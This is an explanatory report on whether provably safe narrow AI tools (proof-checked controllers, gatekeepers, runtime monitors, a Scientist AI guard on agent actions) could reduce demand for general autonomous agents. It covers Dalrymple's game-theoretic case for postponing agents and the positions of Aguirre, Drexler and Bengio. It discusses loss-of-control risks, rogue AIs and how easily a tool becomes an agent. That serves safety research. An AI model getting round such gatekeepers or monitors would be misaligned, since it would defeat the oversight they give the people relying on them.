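# Do provably safe narrow AI tools reduce the demand for general autonomous agents?

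## Tools, agents, proofs and what reduced demand would mean

For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), each program did one kind of job, such as planning routes, filtering spam or playing chess. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, now sell general autonomous agents, which pursue goals over many steps and many kinds of task without a person approving each step. Some of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Many AI safety researchers fear that people could lose control of such systems, and that competition between developers leaves too little time to prevent it.

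Some of these researchers propose first building AI for bounded jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid, with a mathematical proof that it meets a safety requirement. They hope these products would earn enough to ease the pressure to build general agents quickly. Critics reply that agents will outcompete the products, that the products will make people want general AI more, or that customers never drove the competition. Part of the disagreement arises because people on different sides use "tool", "safe" and "demand" in different senses.

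### Origins of the debate

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AGI. He asked Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions should not simply report them. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the question by email for a month, using Google Maps as the model for such a program. A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* turned the idea into a general distinction between tools and agents. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. A tool then shows the calculation to a person, with the likely consequences and the best alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing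 software could run as a tool, and that an AGI could too.

Tallinn had already pointed out how easily a tool could be turned into an agent. Anyone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best action and executes it. Rival groups would have a strong reason to do so, because a tool sits idle while it waits for its user. He also raised an early form of this report's question, whether teams of people equipped with narrow AI could become powerful enough to delay or block AGI. He put the chance that narrow AI would prevent AGI at "nontrivial but significantly below 50%". He was thinking of a political route, in which a world government controls everyone else, rather than a fall in demand for AGI.

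The economic version came later, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which described advanced AI as a collection of bounded services, with agents as only one class of product. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, brought in proof by calling for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees of the sort that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. The same year ARIA (2024), a British government research funder, launched a programme called Safeguarded AI on this basis.

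### Scope, autonomy and assurance

A tool in Karnofsky's sense could be fully general. It might answer questions about medicine, weapons and finance, and it would still be a tool as long as a person decided what to do with the answers. A grid controller with a safety proof is almost the reverse, because it does only one job but does it by itself. Comparing the two requires separating three properties: generality, autonomy and proven safety.

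Scope is the range of tasks a system handles. Autonomy is the degree to which it acts without a person's involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer only watches. They treat the level as the designer's decision, separate from how capable the system is. Assurance is the kind of evidence that the system is safe, which may come from tests or a proof.

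| System | Scope | Autonomy | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Narrow | Advises | Tested |
| Grid controller with a safety proof | Narrow | Acts | Proved |
| Karnofsky's general tool | General | Advises | Tested |
| General autonomous agent | General | Acts | Tested |

A narrow AI tool is an AI system built for one bounded kind of task. It may either advise or act within that task without a human approving each step. A grid controller, for example, may adjust power stations faster than any person could approve the adjustments. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes this combination of few available actions and no supervision as low agency and high autonomy. A verified tool is a narrow AI tool shipped with a checked proof that it meets a stated safety requirement under a stated model of its surroundings.

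The properties are separate in principle, but in practice they sometimes depend on each other. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become attainable as AI becomes more general. Scope also affects assurance, because it is much easier to prove things about a bounded job.

### How a safety proof works

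Developers mostly judge general AI by testing it. Tests can expose dangerous behaviour, but a clean result is evidence of safety only in conditions like those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. That estimate may no longer hold once other motorists get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

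A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases that nobody thought to try. It starts from a world model, a mathematical description of the tool's surroundings. For a grid controller, the model would include the power lines and their limits, the generators, the range of possible demand, and how all of these respond to the controller's commands. A specification then states precisely what the tool must or must not do. It often limits the probability of harm, for instance by requiring that the chance of overloading any line during the next day stay below one in a million. Engineers, or an AI system working for them, then look for a proof certificate, which is evidence that the specification holds in the world model. A small trusted program, the checker, accepts or rejects the certificate.

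A barrier function, one kind of certificate, is a formula that assigns a score to every possible state of the grid. The engineers must show that the grid starts with a score below zero, that every unsafe state scores above zero, and that nothing the world model allows can raise the score. If so, the grid can never reach an unsafe state within the model. If the model includes random events, related certificates instead put an upper limit on the probability of reaching one. Finding a suitable formula for a controller with a neural network inside may take an enormous search, but checking a formula takes far less computation. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for the British programme, therefore leaves the search to AI and keeps the checker small. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. People who trust that code don't need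 to understand the neural network or the proof.

A gatekeeper is a workflow that applies this by letting an AI system act only if a proof certificate shows that the system meets its specification.

The guarantee reaches no further than the world model. If the engineers left out wildfires, the proof covers nothing that happens when a fire takes out a transmission line. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that the proof covers n steps. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

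(1 − ε)ⁿ.

In a hypothetical case, a controller issues one command every five minutes, or 288 a day, and ε is one in ten thousand. The bound is then about 97 per cent for a single day but only about 42 per cent for thirty days. The controller may well do better than that, but the proof does not guarantee it.

An error in the specification is harder to allow for. Karnofsky quoted the computer scientist Wei Dai's worry that someone will prove a design safe, and then the proof or its formal definition of "safety" will turn out to be wrong. Dai noted that this happens often in cryptography, even after decades of practice with such proofs. A proof checker catches mistakes in the proof but not a specification that fails to capture what people meant, so human review has to concentrate on the specification and the assumptions in the world model.

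Engineers can also guard against a wrong world model while the tool is running. A runtime monitor compares incoming measurements with the model, and a backup controller takes over if they disagree. The backup matters because an operator often cannot simply switch off a controller that a working grid depends on.

Narrow products are easier to prove safe mainly because their safety is easier to specify. Control engineers routinely write requirements such as "the system stays within this safe region". Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require an agreed definition of harm and a model of everything its advice might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend their framework to general systems, and their examples include one as ambitious as stabilising the climate. But the applications they call low-hanging fruit are bounded, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot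 make certain pathogens.

### Substitutes and complements

Two products are substitutes if a better or cheaper supply of one lowers demand for the other. They are complements if it raises that demand. Economists measure the relation with the cross-price elasticity, which for general agents and verified tools would be

(percentage change in the quantity of agent work that buyers want) ÷ (percentage change in the price of the tool).

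A positive number means substitutes and a negative number means complements.

A grid operator, for example, may need help with dispatch, which means choosing which power stations run and at what output. It can buy a verified dispatch controller or pay for a general agent that also handles forecasting, maintenance planning and letters to the regulator. If the controller's price falls by 20 per cent and operators then want 10 per cent less work from general agents, the cross-price elasticity is +0.5 and the products are substitutes. If they want 10 per cent more, it is −0.5 and the products are complements.

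The second outcome could occur when an operator trusts its controller to refuse any unsafe command. The operator may then feel able to give a general agent planning work that it used to keep for its staff. Both effects can occur in one company, where the agent loses the dispatch work and gains the planning work. Which effect is larger across an economy is an empirical question, and the answer can change as the tools or the agents improve.

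Falling sales of general agents are poor evidence by themselves that verified tools reduce demand. If a law barred agents from control rooms, sales would drop even if operators wanted agents as much as before. Rising sales do not rule out an effect either, because sales could grow every year and still be lower than they would have been without the tools. Whether tools reduce demand depends on what demand would have been without them, which nobody can observe directly.

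### Whose demand

The grid operator is a customer that pays for agents because it wants work done. Customers may care little about advice itself. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this point using Karnofsky's own example of people who ask for a route but really want to be at their destination without driving. If verified tools reduced customer demand, customers would buy fewer agent subscriptions, or hand less work to agents, at any given price.

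Developers and investors want general agents partly because customers want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI, attributes the labs' work on agents to business sense and the wishes of users. A developer may also want AGI for the power or the lead over rivals that it would bring. In 2012, people told Karnofsky that teams would choose to build agents for these reasons, to gain power quickly and outrace one another. Investors with such hopes can fund a developer for years on little revenue, so a loss of customers might not soon reduce investment. If demand from developers and investors did fall, less money, computing power and staff would go to training general agents.

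States have their own reasons to want general agents, such as military advantage, and they can pay for agents that no company sells. For a state, reduced demand would mostly mean building these agents later. A government might postpone a programme or accept an agreement under which its rivals also wait. Both states and developers can be in a race, meaning that they compete by advancing faster or less carefully than they would if their rivals held back.

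These differences matter because advocates of verified tools make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that customers will buy verified tools instead of agents, which a positive cross-price elasticity would support. The second is that verified tools make the losses from postponing agents tolerable, which can be true even if no customer prefers the tools. A government that holds back general agents for ten years gives up whatever they would have produced in that time. If verified tools supply a good part of that value, the government loses less by waiting, even if every grid operator in the country would buy a general agent on the day it became available. Verified tools could also displace purchases of agents without delaying their development, if operators all chose verified controllers while developers kept training general agents with their investors' money.

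## The argument that verified tools make it affordable to wait

David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and first director of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, gave the most detailed version of the claim about postponement. In the programme's 2024 thesis, he proposed that companies and governments should use the most capable AI only inside gatekeepers for a limited period. He thought rivals could agree to this if the period lasted less than fifteen years and verified systems earned enough in the meantime. The interim value share is the part of unrestricted AI's economic value that verified systems deliver while the world postpones general agents, and he set its minimum at 5 per cent.

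### What the wait is for

Dalrymple wanted to delay general agents rather than abandon them. In the meantime, verified systems would strengthen the world's defences against rogue AIs, meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's control. Once those defences had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, developers could release superhuman agents without restrictions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he gave the example of automated factories that make protective equipment in case someone releases an engineered virus. Engineers would prove that the factory's robots make only masks, so nobody would need to worry about them making drones. The engineers would not have to prove anything about viruses.

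AI research would continue during the wait, because a gatekeeper is built around frontier models. Adapted copies of these models would help scientists write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train the deployed controller. Dalrymple wanted to limit the copies that talk with people to roughly human-level ability. The proof search and the controller could be far more capable, because a checker would examine the results. He later compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use safely inside a properly engineered vessel.

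A participant in the agreement therefore gives up some years of income from unrestricted agents but can keep building powerful models. This makes the agreement cheaper to join but also easier to break, because each participant keeps the models it would need to do so.

### Three objections the programme set out to refute

Little research went into quantitative guarantees in 2024. Dalrymple attributed this to a common belief that the approach would either fail or take too long and deliver too little compared with using frontier models directly. He split this belief into three claims and designed one part of the programme to refute each.

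Some sceptics argued that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. In response, ARIA proposes software that would let grid engineers, epidemiologists and other experts write world models and specifications without knowing advanced mathematics. Models from different fields would have to fit together, since a lockdown during an epidemic also changes electricity demand.

Another objection was that even if people could specify safety, an AI system trained to provably satisfy the specification might perform too poorly to compete economically. The programme's machine-learning team would use simulation to train a controller for an important complex system, with proven limits on the probability of harm. The controller would have to outperform uncertified ones both in ordinary operation and in recovering from adverse events.

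Finally, sceptics expected that nobody would use such systems even if they worked, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI. The programme's applications teams would respond by getting a real organisation to run one in production. In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety matters only if the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives. During an agreed wait, however, a verified controller would face less competition than in an open market. A grid operator could not buy an unrestricted agent, so the controller would only have to improve on the operator's existing software and staff.

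Dalrymple planned to end his programme with a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. That is far less than 5 per cent of the value he expected from unconstrained AI, which he compared to the industrial revolution, but the demonstration was meant to change what experts and governments believed. He estimated that people in 2024 thought the safe path would take 30 years and yield 3 per cent of AI's value along the way. After a successful programme, he expected them to think it would take 13 years and yield 6 per cent, and he expected the true figures to be 10 years and about 17 per cent.

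### The game between two rivals

In an appendix to the thesis, Dalrymple uses a two-player game to show why such beliefs might matter. The players could be companies or states. Each chooses either safe design, which means waiting and using powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees, or mainstream AI, which means building general agents now. Scores range from 0 to 1. An accident with advanced AI gives both players 0, whoever caused it. A player who wins the race with mainstream AI scores 1 if that AI turns out to be aligned, meaning that no accident happens.

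The safe path is worth less than 1 even when everything goes well, because income is lower during the wait. Dalrymple calculates its overall value, α, from the interim value share α₀ and the length of the wait in years, T:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1 ÷ (1 + discount rate).

The discount rate measures how much less people value income the later it arrives. Dalrymple uses 5.33 per cent a year, the main American interest rate when he was writing. At that rate, if AI would produce the same income every year for ever, the first ten years make up about 40.5 per cent of its total present value and later years the other 59.5 per cent. Players who wait ten years keep all of that 59.5 per cent. If verified tools deliver 16.9 per cent of the normal income during the wait, they add 0.169 × 0.405, or about 0.07. The safe path is then worth roughly 0.66 of the total, with only a tenth of that coming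 from the tools and the rest from the agents that arrive after the wait.

The remaining assumptions are these:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | 50% |
| Chance that a lone safe player wins against a mainstream rival | 5% |
| Value the loser keeps if a mainstream player wins | 10% |
| Value the loser keeps if a safe player wins | 99% |

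The last figure is so high because Dalrymple expects safe designs to be multilateral, with the benefits shared no matter who finishes first. If both players choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning.

If both play safe, each can expect the safe path's 0.66, minus about one per cent for the small accident risk and the chance of coming second. If both choose mainstream AI, there is a 50 per cent chance that they lose everything. Otherwise, each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.1, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.55, or about 0.28.

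A player who breaks away while the other plays safe wins 95 per cent of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, so they contribute 0.475 to the player's expected payoff. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the safe player wins and shares the benefits, which raises the total to 0.51. The safe player's expected payoff is only 0.08, partly from the small chance of winning and partly from the tenth of the benefits that a successful mainstream rival would leave.

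| | Rival plays safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Choose mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by playing safe if the rival plays safe (0.66 versus 0.51), and by choosing mainstream AI if the rival does (0.28 versus 0.08). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players wait and one in which both race. In either one, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

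Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, so the agreement needs some form of enforcement. A stag hunt depends on trust instead, because neither side has a reason to stop waiting if each believes the other will continue.

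On Dalrymple's figures, the pessimistic beliefs of 2024 produce a third kind of game, which he calls deadlock. With a wait of 30 years and a share of 3 per cent, both players would rather race each other than wait together. The programme aimed to move the world from deadlock to a stag hunt by changing people's estimates of time and income.

### How much work the tools do in the model

The numbers in the rest of this part are this report's own calculations. They use Dalrymple's formulas and, unless otherwise stated, his parameters.

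Mutual safety is stable for waits of up to about 13 years even if verified tools earn nothing. A player who breaks the agreement gets about 0.5, because mainstream AI ends in an accident half the time. Waiting therefore only has to be worth slightly more than 0.5, and a ten-year wait with no income is worth 0.59. Beyond about 13 years, mutual safety depends on income from the tools, with an interim value share of about 9 per cent needed for a 15-year wait and about 23 per cent for a 20-year wait.

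At the thesis's own limits, a share of 5 per cent and a wait of 15 years, the agreement narrowly fails, because keeping it yields 0.481 and breaking it yields 0.499. At the same share, it would hold for a wait of up to about 14 years. The effect of the planned change in expert opinion, from 30 years and 3 per cent to 13 years and 6 per cent, also comes almost entirely from the shorter wait. At 13 years the agreement would hold without the rise to 6 per cent, but at 30 years it would need a share of 37 per cent.

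The result is much more sensitive to how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. Dalrymple did not derive his 50 per cent from evidence about AI systems. He chose it as the least confident position between the two possible outcomes, accident and no accident. Players who believe in a lower risk find it more attractive to break the agreement, and the tools then have to earn much more to keep them in it:

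| Length of wait | Share needed if accident risk is 50% | If it is 30% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| 10 years | 0% | 28% | 78% |
| 15 years | 9% | 46% | 83% |
| 20 years | 23% | 55% | 86% |

Dalrymple marked one point as the reality after a successful programme, with a ten-year wait and a share of 16.9 per cent. Even there, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma unless they put the accident risk at 34 per cent or more. To escape the dilemma, a developer who thinks the risk is one in ten would need verified tools that earn nearly four fifths as much as unrestricted AI, and such tools would be very different from a set of controllers for grids and supply chains.

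The result also depends on the discount rate, and many private investors want returns well above 5.33 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, a ten-year wait needs an interim share of about 20 per cent instead of none. On the other hand, Dalrymple's formula treats AI's potential income as the same every year. If that income would grow, more of the total would come after the wait, and postponement would cost less.

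The result depends little on the assumption that the safe path is almost free of accidents, which looks very optimistic given that the path ends with the release of superhuman agents. At the success point, the agreement would hold even if the safe path carried an accident risk of 24 per cent, as long as mainstream AI carried a risk of 50 per cent.

An agreement that would be stable once in place may still never form. At the success point, a player does better by playing safe only if it thinks the rival is at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. Verified tools lower this threshold even when the wait is short. For a ten-year wait, the required confidence is 70 per cent if the tools earn nothing, 41 per cent if they deliver half of AI's value and 28 per cent if they deliver all of it. Income during the wait gives each side more to gain from the agreement, so each needs less confidence in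 the other to join.

However, tools alone never end a race that is already under way. Even if they delivered the full value of unrestricted AI, so that players lost nothing by waiting, a player who switched to safe design while the rival raced on would get only about 0.10, against 0.28 for continuing to race. This is because the lone safe player loses 95 per cent of the time, a figure Dalrymple keeps fixed however good the tools are. At the success point, a lone safe player would need a 37 per cent chance of winning before stopping was better than racing on. The conclusion would change if verified tools could give their owner that chance, but the thesis contains no argument that they could. Players would also stop, whatever their rivals did, if they put the accident risk of mainstream AI above about 93 per cent, since winning would then be worth almost nothing.

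The two sides would therefore have to move together, and each would need a way to check on the other. Dalrymple's partial answer was that ARIA would publish the programme's specification language and proof checker openly, so that one country could verify certificates from another country's AI systems and confirm that those systems complied with agreed rules. But a certificate covers only the system it comes with, so the other side could still be running something else in secret. Dalrymple pointed out in The Cognitive Revolution interview that a state can hide a data centre under a mountain, and that advanced AI produces nothing like the fallout or tremors that reveal a nuclear test.

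A model with two players and two options also greatly simplifies the competition between several companies and states, which other models of the race describe in more detail.

### ARIA's change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. It had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the AI behind the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the new team was supposed to create, and he had already been inclined to reject all the applicants. ARIA instead spent the money on the toolkit for writing and checking proofs, which frontier developers can also use to train their models.

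ARIA stopped before anyone had tested whether provably safe controllers perform well enough to compete, so its decision doesn't show that they can't. The reason it gave, rapid progress, suggests that proofs will become easier to produce. But that progress also left less time to develop the approach. When Dalrymple first outlined the approach in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years, which some colleagues thought absurdly optimistic. By July 2026 he believed it would have needed to be ready already to keep dangerous superhuman AI from being deployed.

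ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, and moved that part of the programme to cybersecurity. Projects already under way continued. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA's programme page, progress since then had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Once anyone can buy access to such models, a safer way to deploy them no longer keeps the less safe way off the market. The programme will therefore not produce the large-scale evidence its applications teams were meant to gather on whether industrial buyers adopt verified controllers and what those controllers earn.

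Nora Ammann, who had helped Dalrymple run the programme, succeeded him as director. She made the most direct concession in her May 2026 thesis, where she wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely" and that the programme would work on societal resilience instead. In practice this means software that is hard to attack. ARIA's call for proposals offered £20 million for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. An independent team would try to break the components every eight weeks. By November 2026 the agency was funding eight such projects with £22 million.

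Resilience does not depend on an agreement, since a water company with a provably secure firewall is better protected whether or not anyone postpones general agents. In Dalrymple's game, better defences would make mainstream AI less dangerous and so raise both players' payoffs from racing. If they cut the accident risk from 50 to 30 per cent, the value of mutual racing would rise from 0.28 to 0.39. A ten-year wait, which previously needed no income from tools, would now need a 28 per cent share. By this report's calculation, the programme's new aim therefore makes its old one harder to reach. This is no reason to leave software insecure, but verified tools can weaken the case for waiting as well as help fund the wait.

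Dalrymple was blunter than Ammann in the July 2026 interview. He still thought engineers could build safe containers for powerful AI in narrow applications, but he considered a joint slowdown politically out of reach. One reason was a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a large Chinese project to make advanced chips without foreign equipment. China's leaders have grounds to think the project might succeed, which makes a promise to stay behind less attractive to them and less credible to others. His other reason was that companies and governments see less danger in their own AI than they did in 2024. He said many of them would now rather race than have everyone slow down.

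His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen below 5 per cent. That estimate includes war and deliberate misuse, so it is broader than the accident risk in his model. Putting 5 per cent into the model still shows how far his view had moved, because a ten-year wait would then require verified tools to deliver about 90 per cent of unrestricted AI's value. In the interview he guessed that tasks with fully specifiable answers generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. A share of GDP is not directly comparable with a share of AI's potential value, but he also said that this was far less than unrestricted AI could offer.

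None of this refutes the conditional argument of 2024. Someone who believes in a 50 per cent accident risk and a ten-year wait can put those numbers into the same formulas and still get a stag hunt. Dalrymple agreed in the interview that coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk was that high, and he thought a serious accident could still change people's minds. But he and Ammann no longer expected enough governments and companies to hold the necessary beliefs in time. That is an informed judgement about politics, and it would hold even if verified tools were very profitable.

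An article in Lawfare describes a similar political climate. It traces a shift among liberal democracies from AI safety towards optimism at international meetings, and attributes it to the Trump administration, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's successes. Dalrymple saw more hope for a narrower agreement, in which the United States and China would both keep their most capable models behind safeguards against misuse, which each could accept while continuing to race. Efforts to negotiate something broader have also continued. In December 2026 Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, and warned that these would need the support of both the United States and China.

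## The argument that narrow tools can supply what people want from AI

Dalrymple wanted verified tools to deliver at least 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's value while the world waits. Other advocates of tools expect far more. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thinks tools could provide almost everything people hope to get from AGI. If he is right, even a developer who sees only moderate danger in general agents would lose little by waiting.

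Even if narrow tools can supply what people want, people who could buy or build an agent might still do so, and advocates of tools disagree about whether they would.

### Benefits without AGI

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at mental work). He thinks the danger comes from having all three at or above the level of the best humans, because that would let AI replace people entirely and escape their control. A system that lacks one of the three is easier to manage. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on tools, his examples include an auction bot, which acts on its own but does little besides bid, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players but can only play Go.

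Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre would allow them if they are carefully managed. His "Tool AI" therefore includes narrow AI tools and also a general assistant of roughly human ability that keeps asking its user for instructions.

Aguirre expects most of AI's benefits to lie outside the dangerous overlap, partly because some of the most impressive systems are already narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that researchers had struggled with for decades, and it needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Human experts can also supply what the tools lack. For example, AI doesn't need to be an expert in nuclear physics, because there are already human physicists. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer this way, and he calls the delay "a real cost".

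He also thinks people have barely begun to use the general models they already have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could produce 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything larger. Webb's remark is weak evidence about narrow tools because it concerns general models and has no calculation behind it in the quotation.

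AlphaFold is stronger evidence, but only for one kind of benefit. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre said that developers can train a narrow system for basically any task once they find the right measure of success. Protein folding has such a measure, because researchers can compare a predicted shape with one found in the laboratory. But driving turned out to require broad knowledge of how the world works, and a program that wrote good poetry would probably need a general ability to write. Advising a client or running an office seems to require broad knowledge too.

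For harder tasks, Aguirre suggests a compromise: a developer would spend half its computation on a general model and the other half on making that model superhuman in a few areas. The result would be a tool with a general model inside it. He admits in a footnote that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one. Tallinn raised the same problem with Karnofsky in 2011.

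Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a physicist at MIT, agrees that most benefits of AI do not require AGI, but he defines tool AI differently, as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. For risky systems, he wants a quantitative guarantee of control. A driverless car can be a tool under this definition, and so could an AGI if someone found a way to guarantee control of it. Critics objected that Tegmark was using "tool" for what other researchers call safe or controllable AI.

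The definition matters for demand because, under Tegmark's rules, a company that learned to control AGI could sell it at a great profit. He counts on that prospect to draw money into safety research. He wants to postpone AGI and make developers earn the right to sell it, not to make people stop wanting it. He thinks a controllable version would be worth waiting a couple of decades for.

### Many services instead of one agent

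Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a collection of narrow AI systems can together serve a buyer with many different jobs, who might otherwise prefer a single agent. A company that needs to translate a contract, design a part and plan a delivery can use a separate service for each, and each service stops when its job is done. If the company needs something new, another service develops a system for it. The collection can therefore grow to cover any task an AGI could perform, without any single system pursuing its own goals across all of them. Drexler concluded that once such services existed, a unified agent would add little value.

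No other author in this group comes as close to claiming that tools would displace agents without help. The claim depends on what it takes to join the services together. Someone has to break a project into jobs, pass results from one service to the next and notice when the plan has failed. If an employee does this, the company pays for the employee's time and the project moves at human speed. If software does it without asking for approval, the combined services pursue a goal across many steps and kinds of task, and the company has in effect bought a general autonomous agent. Many agents already work partly this way, with a general model calling search engines, databases and code compilers.

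Drexler's argument therefore convincingly counters the assumption that broad capability requires one unified mind, but it gives much less reason to think that demand for unsupervised work will fall. Aguirre also favours composite systems, provided people can follow what passes between the components. But he says they might take more engineering effort than a single large network, and he relies on limits on computation to make them the practical choice. If he is right about the effort, developers who face no such limits have a reason to build the single network.

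In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a "Scientist AI" with Cohen and other colleagues. It would be a general system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. If a researcher asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the system would return a probability and leave the decision to the researcher. Like Karnofsky's general tool, it would only advise.

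Bengio and his co-authors hoped to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to favour this path, a more modest aim than winning over customers. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a donor-funded non-profit, to develop the idea. Donations can pay for the research, but they are not evidence that companies would buy a Scientist AI rather than an agent.

The proposal would also use the Scientist AI as a guard for agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a threshold. This resembles a gatekeeper with a probability estimate in place of a proof certificate. Only people who have agents need such a guard, and a good one would make agents easier to sell. As a guard, the Scientist AI is therefore a complement to agents, even if its use as a research assistant reduces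 demand for them.

### What would lead people to choose tools

Aguirre does not expect market forces alone to lead companies to choose tools. "This is not going to happen by itself," he told Clearer Thinking, because most commercial pressure favours systems that are as general, capable and autonomous as possible. He saw the cost of computation as a partial exception because it gives companies a reason to use lighter models for simple work, though they had not yet moved far towards specialised ones. In February of that year, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had similarly warned that AI development was heading towards uncontrollable AGI rather than trustworthy tools, and had proposed binding safety standards.

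By 2026 the campaign was giving the market a larger role. In May it published *A Better Path*, a roadmap for keeping AI under human control. According to the announcement, reposted by the campaign's supporter Donline (2026), the promised framework "creates market incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents", and tools are economically competitive. Aguirre discussed the project the same month in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, where he argued for liability, limits on access and international cooperation. So he still expects rules to create the incentives, which buyers and sellers would then respond to as usual.

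The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, tried to describe such a future in detail. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its Tool AI scenario after interviewing specialists, including Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek. In the scenario, society focuses on powerful systems with limited agency and gets many of the benefits people associate with AGI. *Two new AI futures mapped out* gives 2035 as the scenario's end date and describes the work as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction.

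The scenario is therefore not evidence that buyers will prefer tools. Foresight presents it as plausible under certain conditions, and its podcast episode *Tools or Agents?* (2025), again with Aguirre, proposes influencing the outcome through incentives, liability and design choices. Erkers also discussed the trade-off between safety and speed in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025). If the tool path is slower, anyone who takes it voluntarily risks losing business to competitors who don't.

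Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more confident that companies will avoid AI they cannot control, since its errors would make it a bad investment. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread because businesses had to reorganise around it. They also expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they do not want to restrict AGI, so they do not need to show that a restriction would be affordable.

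Driverless taxis fit their account fairly well. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise stopped its driverless service, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business a year later, while its rival Waymo expanded. But California's regulators had suspended Cruise's permits after the accident, so customers were not the only ones enforcing safety.

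Narayanan and Kapoor expect buyers to punish poor control, so an agent that behaved reliably would escape the penalty. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) quotes an argument, drawing on their work, that AI will more often succeed as a collaborator than as a replacement. AI does not follow fixed rules, so it is less trustworthy than ordinary software when it acts alone. Automation has to work almost flawlessly to be useful, whereas a worker can catch a collaborator's mistakes. This gives tools an advantage, but it shrinks as agents improve.

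The authors also ask for different degrees of assurance. Aguirre wants a guarantee for any tool that acts on its own, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. He considers mathematical proof the most ambitious way to provide this guarantee. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will make it possible to prove properties of larger ones, such as that a person can always shut a system down.

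| View | Expected effect of tools | Assurance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Make restrictions on AGI tolerable | Limits on capability, with guarantees for tools that act alone |
| Tegmark | Make restrictions on AGI tolerable | Quantitative guarantees for risky systems |
| Drexler | Make a unified agent unnecessary without a ban | Bounded tasks and resources |
| Bengio | Give decision-makers a safer path than agents | Trustworthy probability estimates |
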